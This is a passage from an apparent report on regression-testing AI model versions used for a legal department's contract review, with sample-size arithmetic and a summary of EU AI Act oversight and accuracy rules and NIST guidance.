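Before switching to a new version of a model, the department should run the old and new versions on saved cases from every domain and compare their costs under its current review policy. In a domain without routine review, the new version should pass the same test the old one did, such as 200 cases without an error for a 1.5% error limit. Until it passes, people should resume reviewing that domain. The department should also repeat these tests when it rewrites a prompt or adopts a new search tool.

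Re-testing costs less than the first test because the department already has the correct answers. Software can compare the new version's outputs with those answers, so a lawyer needs to read only the outputs that differ. If 20 out of 200 differ, the review costs $120 instead of $1,200. The saved cases should be a random sample that nobody has used to improve the prompt.

A test of 200 cases will catch a large decline but not a small one. Reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1.2% would take about 1,100 cases, even if the new version introduced errors without fixing any. The department could run both versions on thousands of archived NDAs and have lawyers read only those where the outputs differ. It should also continue the monthly sample, because new documents may differ from the archive.

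### What do official rules require?

The European Union's AI Act has rules on accuracy and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Reviewing a company's own supplier contracts is probably not a high-risk use, but the rules show what regulators expect where errors could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't specify what share of outputs people must review or what share of errors they must catch. Its most specific requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions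 for some police and border uses.

This wording seems to allow heavier review in some domains than in others. However, *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts most of the responsibility on AI providers, and so doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can warn a hospital about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor has to review in an hour.

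The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. A single overall figure might satisfy that requirement, but *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. This is the closest these articles come to requiring results by domain, and it covers groups of people rather than kinds of work.

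None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

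American guidance from NIST is voluntary but closer to the legal department's problem. NIST's 2023 risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, recommends always pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected use. It says that accuracy measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", so domain results are optional. It also notes that some failures do more harm than others, and that people may need to step in where a system can't detect or correct its own errors.

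NIST is revising the framework. Its accompanying playbook suggests that organisations regularly reassess their measurements and controls, and NIST lists changes in the data, model and setting as reasons to do so. In January 2026 the agency released draft advice on running benchmarks, partly for companies that deploy AI. It introduced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation. For instance, they can't measure how many errors a company's own reviewers miss, so a company that relies on human review has to test its reviewers as well as its model.
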